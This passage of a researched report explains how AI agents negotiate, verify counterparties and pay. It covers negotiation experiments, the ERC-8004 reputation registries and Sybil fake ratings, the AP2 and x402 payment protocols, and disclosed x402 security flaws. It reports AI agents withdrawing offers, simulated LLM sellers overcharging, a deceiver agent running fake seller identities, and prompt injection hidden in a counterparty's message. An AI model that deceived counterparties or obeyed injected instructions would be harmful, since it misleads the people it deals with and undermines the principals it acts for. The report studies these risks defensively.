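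Nguyen and colleagues' comparison is closest to the translation firm's choice because it tested a formula and a language model on the same buying job. The formula followed a set schedule of concessions, conceding faster when the permitted price range was narrow. The language model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS 20B, was given the same price limits and chose its own offers.

| | Formula | Language model |
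|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Savings in completed deals | 69.0% | 64.2% |
| Savings if a failed negotiation counts as zero | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| Deals with the most stubborn carriers | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| Offers withdrawn per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |

Overall, the formula and the language model performed equally well. The formula cost almost nothing to run and never went back on an offer. The model did, although nobody had told it not to. The model's flexibility helped it with stubborn carriers, while the formula kept to its schedule and lost nearly every deal with them.

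### Who should set the numbers

If price is the only open term, a formula should set it and the model should only write the messages. Such a formula did as well as a mid-sized language model, and its owner can trace every offer to a rule. The formula uses only the price from the translator's message, so an instruction the translator hides in the text can't raise the firm's offer. The instruction also can't make the model reveal the firm's limit if the model isn't given that limit.

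The price should arrive in a fixed field, since a model that extracts it from prose can misread it or be fooled. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* adds a program that checks each message against the rules of alternating offers before delivering it. With fixed formats, both models tested reached agreement in all 30 of their negotiations, compared with about 97 and 93 percent in free conversation. The difference is only one or two deals per model, which is weak evidence that fixed formats produce more agreements. The checks also made the outcomes more consistent, which may matter more to a firm that runs thousands of negotiations.

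Removing the conversation seems to be a mistake. When Liang and Xu limited their agents to bare numbers, agreements fell from 98.9 to 96.4 percent, and the surplus obtained fell from 95.4 to 92.8 percent of the maximum. If a formula sets the price, an agent might even be able to be friendly without earning less. Warm agents in the MIT competition may have earned less per deal because their friendliness led them to make concessions, which a model can't do if it can't change the price. None of these experiments tested a warm model with a fixed formula, so the firm would have to try it.

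The model should have a larger role when the terms are not fixed in advance. A translator might say it could finish sooner if it skipped the appendix, an option not listed in any schedule. The model can recognize this as a new term and propose a package, but a program should still calculate the package's value to the firm and compare it with the alternatives. Models make mistakes in that arithmetic, exceed budgets written into their prompts, and often accept the first proposal they receive.

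Giving the model full freedom makes the most sense when the deal is unusual and has many terms, the possible losses are small, and the firm has a strong model. Even then, a program should check every acceptance for a loss. With a weak model, the formula should set the price in every deal, because the model may accept a contract that loses money.

For tonight's translation, the firm could use a schedule that rises from $20 to $34, with β somewhat above 1 because it has no alternative. It should vary the steps slightly from job to job, so that a translator it hires often can't learn the pattern and wait for higher offers. The model would write polite messages around each price and look for terms to trade. If the translator is still asking $36 when the schedule ends, the agent should ask a person before walking away, since holding to the $34 target would lose the firm a $4 gain.

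## Checking a counterparty's identity and record

A translation service that the firm has never used offers to do the job for $30 and points to 200 good ratings. Before accepting, the firm's agent needs to know whether this is the same service that earned those ratings, who will answer for it if the translation is bad, and whether the translation is likely to be good. Evidence on one point may not help with the others. For example, a signature can show that the same service translated 200 contracts last year without showing whether the translations were good or who runs the service.

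### Who is behind the key

If a service signs every message with the same private key, its customers can tell that they are dealing with the same key holder, unless someone has stolen or bought the key. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for registering agents on blockchains, makes each identity a token that its owner can transfer, including by selling it. A cheat could therefore buy an honest translator's identity along with its good ratings.

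The software behind an identity can also change. In *ERC-8004*, the standard's discussion thread, an AI developer objected that an agent's signature doesn't cover the language model it runs on. A translation agent could switch to a cheaper model and keep its record. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an identity link the operator, the service's address, the model or software version, control of the wallet, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behavior. Even then, the version would often be the operator's own claim.

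To learn whom the firm could sue, its agent needs to see a credential from a bank, company register or someone else who has checked the service's owner. Agents have no common way to present such a credential yet. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Cerf, one of the internet's designers, was joining a project to build a lasting record of who is behind each agent. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes several groups discussing the problem at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan also asks what identifying an agent means for the people it acts for. A translator needs to know that someone will pay, but not necessarily which company is about to sign a contract in Germany.

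### The market for lemons

Even a service with a known owner may do poor work. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was the used-car market, where bad cars are called "lemons."

Suppose half of the translators are careful. They get the contract right 95 percent of the time and spend $26 on it. The other half are careless, get it right 30 percent of the time and spend $5. A correct translation is worth $40 to the firm and a faulty one nothing, so a careful translator's work is worth $38 on average and a careless translator's $12. If the firm can't tell them apart, it will pay at most the average, $25. Careful translators can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave. The firm then realizes that only careless translators remain and pays at most $12. A careful translator and the firm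 could have shared a surplus of $12 ($38 minus $26), but the translator can't convince the firm that it is careful.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies this argument to the skills that agents advertise. An agent card lists skills but has no field for how often the agent succeeds at them, so a careful translation agent and a careless one can publish the same card. The careless one need not be lying, because a language model's description of its own abilities can be wrong. Subcontracting makes the problem worse. If three agents in a chain are each right 85 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the final result is right only about 61 percent of the time.

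Good providers may also stay in the market but stop paying for quality. In Mittal's simulation, providers could pay to raise their success rate from 55 to 92 percent, and half did so at the start. When buyers took advertisements at face value, the share that paid fell nearly to zero within a few rounds. When a false claim cost a provider 1.5 times what it gained, the share settled at 58 percent. The simulation used no language models and assumed all the costs and success rates, so it illustrates the argument without testing it.

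Mittal adapts three remedies from economics for agents. In *signaling*, the seller offers evidence that a worse seller couldn't easily copy. Any translator can claim to be "92 percent accurate", but a dated benchmark result that anyone can reproduce is harder to fake. Mittal recommends that the result include the software version and an expiry date.

In *screening*, the buyer tests the seller. The firm could send five clauses for which it already has a good translation. If a careful translator gets each clause right 98 percent of the time and a careless one 80 percent, the careful one passes the whole test 90 percent of the time and the careless one 33 percent. With ten clauses, the figures are 82 and 11 percent, so a longer test keeps out more careless translators but also rejects more careful ones. An independent auditor could run the test once for many buyers. Mittal wants auditors to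 publish transcripts that others can rerun, which would expose invented results but not a biased choice of test.

These remedies work only if pretending to be good costs more than it earns. A careless translator who passes as careful can charge $26 a job instead of $12, which adds up to an extra $1,400 over 100 jobs. That is far more than it costs to do one test properly and then switch to a cheaper model. Buyers therefore have to repeat their tests or use the third remedy, *reputation*, which makes past failures reduce future income.

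### Turning ratings into a score

A common way to turn good and bad ratings into a score is the *beta rule*:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

A translator with 8 good ratings and 2 bad ones scores (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75. The rule estimates the chance that the next job will go well, assuming that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely before any ratings. A newcomer therefore scores 0.50. One good rating raises this only to 0.67, whereas a simple percentage would be 100 percent. With 80 good and 20 bad ratings, the score is 0.79, because the larger sample leaves less doubt.

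Old ratings may describe software that the translator no longer uses. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) describes Cairn, a rating service for agents that uses a version of the beta rule in which ratings lose weight with age. Suppose a rating loses half its weight every month, the 8 good ratings are two months old, and the 2 bad ones are new. The good ratings then count as 2 and the bad ones count in full, so the score falls from 0.75 to 0.50. This drop is a useful warning if the translator has just changed models.

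The rule assumes that ratings are honest. If the translator adds 100 false good ratings, its score rises from 0.75 to 109/112, or 0.97, and it looks better than a rival with 30 genuine good ratings and one bad one.

### One party posing as many

Software can create 100 keys in a moment, which lets one person post 100 false reviews under different identities without needing accomplices or much time. In 2002 John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, named the tactic of posing as many parties the *Sybil attack*, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, this attack is always possible except under unrealistic conditions, such as everyone having about the same computing power and proving it at the same time. An open network has no such authority, so its defenses can only make Sybil identities harder to create or less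 useful.

One defense is to charge for each identity. If registration costs $20, a cheat who collects $25 in advance and disappears still makes $5. A $50 fee would make this unprofitable, but an honest newcomer who earns $4 a job would need 13 jobs to recover it. A refundable deposit is easier on newcomers, though someone has to decide when the owner loses it.

Another defense against fake ratings is to accept ratings only from paying customers, as eBay does, but a translation agent can hire itself. A false $25 sale on eBay would cost about $3.50, based on the average share of sales that eBay earns. On a blockchain, the agent can move $25 between its own accounts for a network fee of perhaps less than a cent, then reuse the $25 for the next false sale.

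A rating system can also give more weight to raters whom others trust. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, starts with a few known parties. In each round of the calculation, agents pass their trust to those they have rated well, and a fixed share *a* goes back to the known parties:

new trust = (1 − *a*) × trust received from others + *a* × starting trust

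Suppose *a* is 0.2 and the only known party is a law firm's agent, which gives all its trust to an honest translator. The translator gives all of its own trust back. A ring of fake reviewers that rate only one another gets no trust, however many members it has. But if the ring fools the law firm's agent once and receives a tenth of that agent's trust, it ends up with 19 percent of all the trust in the network, because its members never pass any to outsiders. The method also gives no trust to an honest newcomer that no trusted agent has rated. Somebody also has to choose the known parties, which then do part of an intermediary's job.

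### What ERC-8004 records

ERC-8004 is an attempt to give agents a public record without a platform to run it. The August 2025 draft by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), *ERC-8004*, sets out three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and leads to a file that describes its services.
- The Reputation Registry records feedback.
- The Validation Registry records independent checks, for example by a validator who puts up a deposit and reruns the job.

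In that draft, an agent had to authorize a customer before the customer could rate it. This would have stopped rivals from posting fake bad ratings, but a translator could still have authorized its own fake customers. The version in use lets any account rate any agent, except that an agent's owner or operator can't rate it from the registered account.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (June 2026, revised October), Xiong, Li and colleagues measured how people use the first two registries. They collected 173,473 registrations on three blockchains, from the start of the system to May 13, 2026. They found no Validation Registry operating on the main networks.

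| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
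| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of a false rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The share of registrations that lead to a working service is probably lower than the top row suggests. Xiong and colleagues call these services live in their abstract, but they count any service that the file declares. ASPERN, a commercial site that tracks agents, tried to reach 2,088 agent hosts on November 30, 2026, and got a successful response from 279.

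Fifty-three percent of registrations on Ethereum and 37 percent on Base never pointed to a file. Some empty registrations are innocent, because a platform may register identities in bulk and hand them out later. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 to separate addresses. On BNB Smart Chain, most registrations had a valid file, but two templates supplied 85 percent of the usable descriptions.

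### How cheaply a score can change

The Reputation Registry has no standard scale. Reviewers attach a label and a number, and Xiong and colleagues found ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Even the label "review" covered scores out of 5 and out of 100, so an average of these numbers means very little. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, their scores on the two chains were practically unrelated.

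The registry's program reports a plain average and accepts almost any number, so one rating can move a score to almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its score down to zero. A limit of 100 on each rating would prevent this but would not make false ratings expensive. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten more at 100 to reach 90, which would cost less than 3 cents on Base. Most agents had so few ratings that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one such rating.

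Xiong and colleagues compare this cost with what agents earn. Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could trace to them, the median total received was $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of a false rating. Few people would bother to steal 70 cents, so the ratio overstates the risk. The study doesn't show that anyone lost money to a false score. However, the groups that produce ratings in bulk may be building records for later use.

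To find Sybils, the researchers looked up which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account, and flagged reviewers who shared a funder. A shared funder doesn't prove a common owner, since a company could fund accounts for many separate people, but some groups are hard to explain that way. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73 percent of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts were never active again.

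Removing the flagged ratings eliminated most of the scores, because those agents had no other ratings. Among agents that did have others, the flagged ratings had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base.

The designers of ERC-8004 expected some of this. Their specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybils and leaves filtering to outside services. Xiong and colleagues argue that the standard should do more itself, and propose six changes:

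- Apply one standard test of whether an agent is active, and hide those that fail it.
- Give each label a fixed unit and range.
- Use a median or a similar average that extreme values can't move, and limit the influence of each reviewer, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Require evidence of a payment or task, or at least show which ratings have it.
- Make influence cost more when more money depends on the score, for example through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer can lose.
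- Group reviewers by funder or verified identity, and limit the influence of each group.

The researchers didn't build or test these changes. Limiting extreme values is easy, and one project based on ERC-8004 already restricts ratings to between 0 and 100. Grouping by funder would work less well once cheats knew about it, because they could fund each account from a different source. Requiring proof of payment would leave very few ratings. Of the 669 ratings on Base that recorded an x402 payment, 668 pointed to payments into the same escrow contract, run by a platform called the Agent Commerce Protocol. Nearly all the ratings with the best evidence therefore depended on an intermediary.

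More registrations haven't solved the problem. At the start of December 2026, ASPERN counted 2,358,039 registrations across a larger set of blockchains. Ten addresses had written 34 percent of the 911,582 ratings ASPERN had read, and 92 percent of rated agents had only one rater. For now, the firm's agent should use ERC-8004 to look up a service's address and ignore the average score.

### When buyers learn the quality afterward

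Ratings should work best when buyers discover what they bought and report it honestly. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested this in a simulated used-car market with 12 buyers and 12 sellers, all language-model agents. A single deceiver secretly ran zero, three, six or nine of the sellers, depending on the test. It sold only poor cars, described them as better ones, and wrote in a different style for each seller it ran.

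Buyers saw a sample of listings, each with a price, a description and the seller's score, which was the share of good votes among the seller's last ten. After a purchase, they learned the car's true quality and could vote. When the score of one of the deceiver's identities fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced that identity with a new one that started at 0.8. Each setting ran three times for 50 rounds, with Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4 as the buyers.

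The deceiver took less than 5 percent of sales revenue with three false identities and 10 to 17 percent with nine, although it then ran three-quarters of the sellers. The buyers thus avoided most of the fraud, but they also traded less. Bids fell from about ten a round with three false identities to six with nine, perhaps partly because only three honest sellers remained.

Honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores, while the deceiver's scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues conclude that buyers didn't systematically use this gap. In a test where the deceiver had six false identities, they told Gemini buyers to compare each price with the usual range for the claimed quality and to check whether the seller's score fitted the description. This reduced the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30 percent, and buyers nearly broke even instead of making large losses.

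The starting score of 0.8 helped the deceiver because it could abandon a bad identity and immediately regain most of its reputation. A starting score of 0.5, as under the beta rule, would make this less rewarding, but honest newcomers would find it harder to make their first sale.

### When buyers can't judge the work

Unlike car buyers in that market, who eventually learned the truth, patients and owners of broken machines may never learn whether they needed the treatment or repair they paid for. Economists call these services *credence goods*. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1.

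In each of 16 rounds, every buyer had a large or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the seller could tell which. Treatment for a large problem cost the seller $6 and also fixed small ones. Treatment for a small problem cost $2. A solution was worth $10 to the buyer, who could instead stay out of the market and keep $1.60. Buyers learned their earnings, so they could tell if a problem remained unsolved, but not whether they had paid for more treatment than they needed.

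In half of the markets, sellers kept the same label throughout, so buyers could remember how each had treated them. In the others, the labels changed every round. The researchers also varied the sellers' instructions. The next table covers markets where sellers could charge for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one, and includes results from an earlier experiment with people.

| Sellers | Large problems given the cheap treatment, without reputation | With reputation | Buyer's average gain per round, without reputation | With reputation |
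|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | 99.8% | 86.7% | $1.61 | $2.87 |
| Told to maximize their own payoff | 100% | 100% | $2.50 | $0.87 |
| Told to care only about fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% | $5.55 | $4.42 |
| Told to maximize the joint payoff | 6.4% | 3.4% | $6.23 | $6.42 |
| People | 73% | 64% | $1.21 | $0.94 |

Reputation had little effect on sellers' honesty, while their instructions had a very large one. That doesn't help a buyer on an open network, who can't see the seller's prompt. Buyers facing selfish sellers did worse with reputation than if they had stayed out of the market. Erlei and Meub found that buyers mainly responded to low prices and didn't punish sellers who had cheated them. When sellers had to charge for the treatment they actually gave, reputation raised total income for sellers with selfish instructions or no stated goal, but nearly all of them still gave the cheap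 treatment for large problems.

The experiment's conditions made it hard for reputation to work. Each buyer knew only its own history with a seller, so the results don't show how public ratings would perform. Everyone also knew that the market would end after round 16. In theory, a selfish seller has no reason to be honest in the last round, so buyers expect to be cheated then whatever the seller does in round 15. That leaves the seller no reason to be honest in round 15 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

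Liability was more effective. In one-round markets, buyers almost always stayed out unless prices were low enough. When a rule required sellers to solve the problem, every buyer took part, although sellers with selfish instructions or no stated goal still overcharged. Such a rule works only if someone can find the seller and enforce it, so knowing who is responsible for an agent may be more useful than a long list of ratings.

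A firm that can't read German is in a similar position to these buyers. It can report that the file arrived on time and looked complete, but not whether the translator got "indemnify" right, so 200 good ratings from such customers are mainly evidence of punctuality. The firm could ask a German-speaking lawyer to check some of the twelve pages, chosen at random after delivery. If three pages contain serious errors, checking two pages will find at least one of the three 45 percent of the time, and checking four will 75 percent of the time. The lawyer may cost more than the $30 translation, so the firm might save this check for contracts where a mistake would be expensive, and for translators that are new or have changed their software.

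## Paying

The firm's agent has settled on a translator and a price of $30. Paying involves three tasks that are easy to confuse. Someone has to prove that the firm allowed the purchase. The two sides have to complete a *checkout*, which records what the firm is buying, the total price and the terms. And the money has to move. One task can succeed while another fails. For example, a $30 transfer can go through even though the firm's manager approved only $25.

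Several companies have published protocols, or rules for the messages that agents, sellers and payment firms exchange. Most cover only part of the work.

| Protocol | Proving permission | Completing the checkout | Moving the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 (Coinbase) | Shows only that someone with the buyer's key signed | Only a price for one web request | Yes, usually in stablecoins |
| Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2 (Google) | Yes, with signed limits | Secures a checkout that another protocol runs | No, but it works with cards and x402 |
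| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | Partly, through a restricted payment token | Yes | Leaves this to a payment company |
| Machine Payments Protocol (Stripe and Tempo) | Much as in x402 | Much as in x402 | Yes |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | Shows which agent is calling, not what its principal approved | No | No |
| Agent Pay (Mastercard) | Through a related standard, Verifiable Intent | No | Yes, through the card network |

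### One x402 payment

Suppose the agent needs today's exchange rate and a data service charges $0.001 for it. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* describes the exchange that follows:

1. The agent sends an ordinary web request for the rate.
2. The server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required." The reply gives the price, the token and blockchain that the seller accepts, and the seller's address.
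3. The firm's checking program compares these terms with its limits and signs an authorization to pay $0.001 to that address. The authorization has an expiry time and a one-time number, which the blockchain accepts only once.
4. The agent repeats its request with the authorization attached.
5. The server asks a *facilitator*, a service that checks x402 payments and submits them to the blockchain, whether the signature is valid and the buyer has enough money.
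6. If so, the server looks up the rate but doesn't send it yet.
7. The facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain and waits for confirmation that the money has moved.
8. The server sends the rate, along with details of the settlement.

The facilitator can't raise the price or redirect the money, because either change would invalidate the signature. A seller can also do the facilitator's work itself. According to Coinbase's *How it works*, the seller chooses which tokens to accept, most commonly USDC, a dollar stablecoin.

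The buyer doesn't need an account, and according to x402's *Client / Server*, the server doesn't have to keep track of its clients. This is convenient for a single lookup, but it leaves the buyer solely responsible for checking that a payment is permitted. The x402 specification excludes the buyer's budget management, so the firm's own checking program has to enforce the $40 limit. As a second safeguard, the firm can keep only $50 in the agent's account, so that neither a thief nor a model making an error can spend more.

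In this example the buyer signs for an exact price. x402 also has an "upto" scheme, in which the buyer signs for a maximum and the seller collects the actual cost afterward. This scheme suits work whose cost nobody knows until it is done, such as a long answer from a language model.

### Signed limits in AP2

AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, handles permission through *mandates*, signed statements of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers the goods and terms, and a payment mandate covers the money. *AP2 Mandates*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for online checkouts, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

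AP2's *Flow Examples* includes a purchase made while the user is away. For the translation, the firm's manager would review the limits on a screen that no language model controls and sign an *open* version of each mandate before leaving. The open mandates set out what the agent may buy and how much it may spend, name the agent's public key, and should expire as soon as the task allows.

Once the agent agrees on terms, the translator signs a checkout that lists the job and the total. The agent then signs two *closed* mandates, one to accept this checkout and one to authorize payment for it. Both contain the checkout's digital fingerprint, so nobody can attach the payment to a different order. The company that holds the firm's payment details checks the payment mandates and issues a payment token. The translator checks the checkout mandates, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs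 to this checkout. Both sign receipts. If the manager is present throughout, they just approve the final checkout.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. Ordinary code must check the mandates, even when a seller uses a language model to talk to customers. This has the same effect as the firm's checking program, except that companies outside the firm also enforce the limits.

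AP2 suits shoes better than translations because its standard limits on what an agent may buy are lists of acceptable sellers and item numbers, and a translation made to order has no item number. The firm could define a new kind of limit for "a twelve-page contract in German by seven," but the translator's software would have to support it. A seller that is unsure what the buyer wants can also require the manager to come back and confirm.

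The payment mandate uses whole cents, so the firm's $40 limit would be written as 4000, and a price of $0.001 is too small to write. The documentation breaks this rule in its example of a price limit, 100.50. A program that read 4000 as dollars would raise the firm's limit a hundredfold, so it is worth testing for this error before launch.

Another weak point is that an agent could reuse a mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one. This rule stops an honest agent from buying two translations, but a compromised agent could ignore it, so whoever issues the payment token would have to keep track of which mandates have already been used.

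If the firm and the translator later disagree, the mandates and receipts show what each side approved. AP2 leaves the rules for deciding the dispute to others, and the records don't show whether the translation was good.

AP2 has changed quickly. According to the online guide *Protocol Deep Dive*, in April 2026 it covered only card payments made with the user present, whereas version 0.2 also covers payments made while the user is absent. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, to keep it independent of any one platform, as the company explains in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. An Alliance working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing it. Not every shop will accept mandates, because in the August 2026 version of UCP, AP2 is an optional extension that works only if both the shop and the agent's platform support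 it.

### The other protocols

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe announced in September 2025, mainly connects an assistant such as ChatGPT to a shop's own checkout, so the shop still calculates the total and accepts or refuses the order. *Protocol Deep Dive* describes the protocol as tied to a single payment route, Stripe's Shared Payment Token. The token lets the shop charge the customer up to a set amount within a set time, without seeing the card number. It limits spending more simply than AP2's mandates do, but records less about what the customer wanted.

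Stripe's other protocol, the Machine Payments Protocol, is closer to x402 and also starts with a 402 reply. Stripe developed it with Tempo, a blockchain company. Sellers can use it to accept cards as well as stablecoins. An agent can set money aside once and draw on it for many small payments, which avoids a separate settlement for each request.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has the narrower purpose of helping online shops recognize genuine shopping agents. Shops block many bots, and may want to admit these agents while keeping out software that copies their prices. The agent signs its web requests so that the shop can check where they come from. The signature identifies the agent but doesn't show what its principal approved.

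Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a token in place of the card number, and Agent Pay for Machines is its version for payments between machines. Mastercard also contributed Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardizes how people define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardizes how others check that consent as evidence.

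These protocols can work together. An agent could identify itself with Visa's protocol, complete a checkout under UCP, prove its permission with AP2, and pay by card or through x402.

### What a payment costs

A typical American card fee is 2.9 percent plus 30 cents. The 30 cents hardly matters for a large purchase but makes cards impractical for very small ones. A blockchain transfer costs about the same whatever the amount. The table is based on an assumed network fee of $0.002 and an assumed fee of $0.01 for a batch of 1,000 payments.

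| Method | Fee on a $0.001 lookup | Fee on a $30 translation |
|---|---|---|
| Card | $0.30, or 300 times the price | $1.17, or 3.9% |
| Separate blockchain payment | $0.002, or twice the price | $0.002, or 0.007% |
| Share of a batch of 1,000 | $0.00001, or 1% | $0.00001, or almost nothing |

Even a fee of a fraction of a cent is too high for the lookup, so very small payments need batching. Circle, which issues USDC, offers this for x402. The buyer signs each payment as usual, but Circle's Gateway service collects the authorizations and settles only the net amounts. If two agents owe each other $5 and $3, a single transfer of $2 settles both debts. The blockchain fee then applies once per batch, but the seller relies on another intermediary between the sale and the final settlement.

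A prepaid account is an older solution. If the firm buys $10 of credit by card, the fee is $0.59, or 5.9 percent, and the credit pays for 10,000 lookups. Prepaying makes sense for a service the agent uses every day, but less sense for one it may never use again, since the firm could lose its unused credit.

### What the card fee buys

x402's exact payments are irreversible, and any refund is up to the seller. With a card, the firm can dispute the charge if the translation never arrives. Assuming that the translator passes its card fee on to the firm, this protection costs about $1.17 more than a blockchain payment. If every justified dispute recovered the full $30, the card would be worth the extra cost whenever the chance of a failed job was above 3.9 percent. If only half of those disputes succeeded, it would have to be above 7.8 percent.

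In the earlier examples, careful translators failed 5 percent of the time and careless ones 70 percent. Paying by card is clearly better with a careless translator, but with a careful one it depends on how disputes turn out. Card companies can deal with a missing file more easily than with a badly translated clause, so the firm may recover less than half. For the lookup, a refund of a tenth of a cent isn't worth asking for.

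Reversible payments also create a risk for the seller. A translator can't take back a file that the firm has read, so a dishonest firm could keep the translation and dispute the charge. A translator might therefore offer a lower price for irreversible payment. Outside developers have built refund and escrow services on top of x402. These services restore some of the buyer's protection but add to the cost.

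Card networks also look for unusual spending, and banks often return money that a thief has spent. If someone steals the private key to a stablecoin account, the firm will probably not get the money back, but it can limit the loss by keeping a small balance in the account.

### Security tests of x402

In x402, a web server answers within a fraction of a second, but the blockchain takes longer to confirm a payment. Two 2026 studies examined what can go wrong during that delay. One of them, *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026), sets out five guarantees that a seller's system must keep and traces each failure to the protocol itself, the software kits that developers build on, or the way a seller set up its service.

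| Guarantee | What failed in the tests | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| A payment buys only the item that the buyer chose | The signature covered the seller and the price but not the item | Protocol |
| One authorization buys one delivery | Some servers delivered twice and collected once | Software kits |
| The payment covers the price | A variable bill could exceed what the buyer's authorization allowed | Protocol |
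| The seller delivers only if it receives a confirmed payment | Some servers delivered first and then failed to collect | Seller's setup |
| Costly work starts only once the money is confirmed or set aside | Servers relied on a check that didn't reserve any money | Protocol and seller's setup |

Ling and colleagues tested Coinbase's official software kits, its facilitator on a live blockchain, and a live AI service run by the software company Thirdweb. They used only their own accounts. A payment signed for one item unlocked a different item at the same price in all 100 trials. The facilitator test produced duplicate deliveries in 3 of 50 rounds. In one test of variable pricing, the service completed 50 requests but collected payment for only 4.

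Of the 868 web hosts in Coinbase's catalog, 38 percent offered at least two items at the same price, which is necessary for swapping one item for another. At most that share of hosts is exposed to the flaw, and the figure isn't evidence that anyone has exploited it.

Li and colleagues, whose work on catalogs appears above, also tested payment. They sent more than 25,000 requests in 48 configurations, mostly on their own machines and a test network, and examined three software kits and four live test-network services. One service made 248 deliveries for a single $0.001 payment, which the blockchain settled only once. On another, a web cache stored a paid response and gave it to people who hadn't paid. Sellers can prevent this with a standard instruction not to store the response.

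Most of these failures cost the seller money, but one could cost the translation firm money when it is the buyer. In Li and colleagues' test, someone other than the seller's facilitator submitted a valid payment first. The money reached the seller, but the server didn't recognize the payment and refused the request. After a refusal, the firm's agent should therefore check the blockchain for the first payment before it pays again.

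Li and colleagues also measured how waiting for a more secure confirmation affects risk and delay. A blockchain network occasionally replaces its newest blocks, and payments recorded in them can disappear. In a simulation with a 5 percent chance of replacement, sellers that didn't wait delivered up to 5.18 percent of orders for payments that later disappeared. Waiting for 12 blocks reduced this to about zero but raised the typical delay from 1.6 to 25.1 seconds. The 5 percent was an assumption, and the researchers saw no replacements on the test network, so the actual risk may be much lower. They recommend waiting for at least three blocks for purchases below $1 and twelve for those above $10. A 25-second delay would be a nuisance for the lookup but wouldn't matter for a translation due in the morning.

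### What the developers fixed

Ling and colleagues reported their findings to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026. They describe two repairs to related faults. In February 2026, Coinbase corrected software that could produce invalid signatures when it signed several payments at once. In March, x402's developers added a temporary record of payments in progress on the Solana blockchain, so that software can reject repeats for two minutes. Ling and colleagues call this a partial fix and propose extending the idea to Ethereum-style blockchains, including Base. They report no fix that ties a payment to a particular item. Li and colleagues also reported their findings to Coinbase but don't mention any repairs.

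Ling and colleagues propose mostly straightforward remedies. The buyer's signature should cover the item as well as the price. The facilitator should mark an authorization as in use when it arrives, rather than when the payment settles. The seller should hold back the result until it has the money, or collect in small installments while it works.

The researchers built a version with several of these defenses, though not the link between payment and item. No attack succeeded in 500 trials, and the defenses added about 28 milliseconds to a typical request. The researchers conclude with 95 percent confidence that an attack would succeed at most 0.6 percent of the time. But the 500 requests included 100 ordinary queries and 100 that only required a lot of reasoning. If only the 300 hostile requests are counted, the limit is about 1 percent.

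### Bills for work the buyer can't see

Sellers that use language models can face a pricing problem that better software can't solve. These models produce text in small pieces called *tokens*, and many also produce "thinking" tokens that the customer never sees. The seller pays for both kinds. If it charges only for the tokens in the visible answer, two answers of the same length will have the same price but may cost the seller very different amounts to produce.

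Suppose the same translation costs a service $1 to produce if its model thinks briefly and $16 if it thinks at length. The price depends only on the translation, so it must be the same in both cases.

| Price | What a customer with a $1 job pays | What the seller recovers on a $16 job |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | The cost | One-sixteenth of the cost |
| $4 | 4 times the cost | A quarter of the cost |
| $16 | 16 times the cost | The full cost |

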